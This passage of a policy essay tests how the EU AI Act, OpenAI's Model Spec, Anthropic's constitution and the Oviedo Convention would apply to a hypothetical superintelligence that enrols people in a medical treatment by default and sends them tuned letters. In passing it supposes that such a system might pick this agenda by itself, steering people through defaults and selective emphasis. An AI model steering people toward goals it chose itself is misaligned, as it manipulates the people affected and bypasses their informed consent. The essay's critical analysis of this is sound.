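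To apply the harm requirement, a regulator would have to judge the treatment, but it could check the forecast no better than anyone else. Averages could also mislead it. If the treatment seriously harmed 1% of the 20 million people who would have it only because of the default, 200,000 people would be seriously harmed, however much the others gained.

The guide *Prohibited AI Practices* explains that consent can't make a banned practice lawful, so neither a referendum nor advance consent would legalize a harmful scheme that falls under the ban. It lists fines of up to €35 million or 7% of a company's worldwide annual turnover.

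The current text of Article 50, reproduced in Eduverse's *Transparency obligations for certain AI systems*, requires providers to design systems that interact directly with people so that those people know they are dealing with an AI, unless it is obvious. Providers must also put machine-readable marks on AI-generated content. Both duties took effect on 2 August 2026, but according to the law firm Addleshaw Goddard, systems already on the market had until 2 December 2026 to comply with the marking duty.

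The health service could meet the first duty with the sentence "An AI system wrote this letter", if a letter counts as direct interaction at all. Article 50 doesn't require the service to explain why it chose the default or how many drafts it compared. Judging by Rauchfleisch and Jungherr's chatbot experiment, the law requires the kind of disclosure that protects people least.

OpenAI's Model Spec describes how the company wants its models to behave. Its 2025 versions forbid models to steer users in pursuit of an agenda of their own, and count psychological manipulation, hiding relevant facts and selective emphasis as ways of steering. Unlike Article 5, this rule doesn't require harm, so it covers the tuned letters better. Whether it covers the default depends on whose agenda enrolment is. If parliament asked for the scheme, the agenda isn't the system's own. If the system decided by itself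 that people should have better memories, the agenda arguably is its own, even though its aim is to help.

Anthropic's 2026 constitution for its Claude models includes a test similar to the publicity condition. It treats influence that Claude wouldn't be comfortable disclosing as a sign that something has gone wrong. The enrolment scheme passes this test easily, since the superintelligence is comfortable sending the notice. The constitution is also a set of rules that Anthropic writes for its own products and can rewrite.

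The rule most likely to stop the scheme concerns medical consent rather than AI. The Council of Europe's Oviedo Convention of 1997, which about thirty countries have ratified, allows medical interventions only after the person has given free and informed consent, with exceptions such as emergencies. Leaving a letter unanswered doesn't count as consent, so although the health service in those countries could book everyone an appointment by default, a doctor would have to ask each person who came whether they wanted the treatment. The man who never opened his notice wouldn't be there to be asked.
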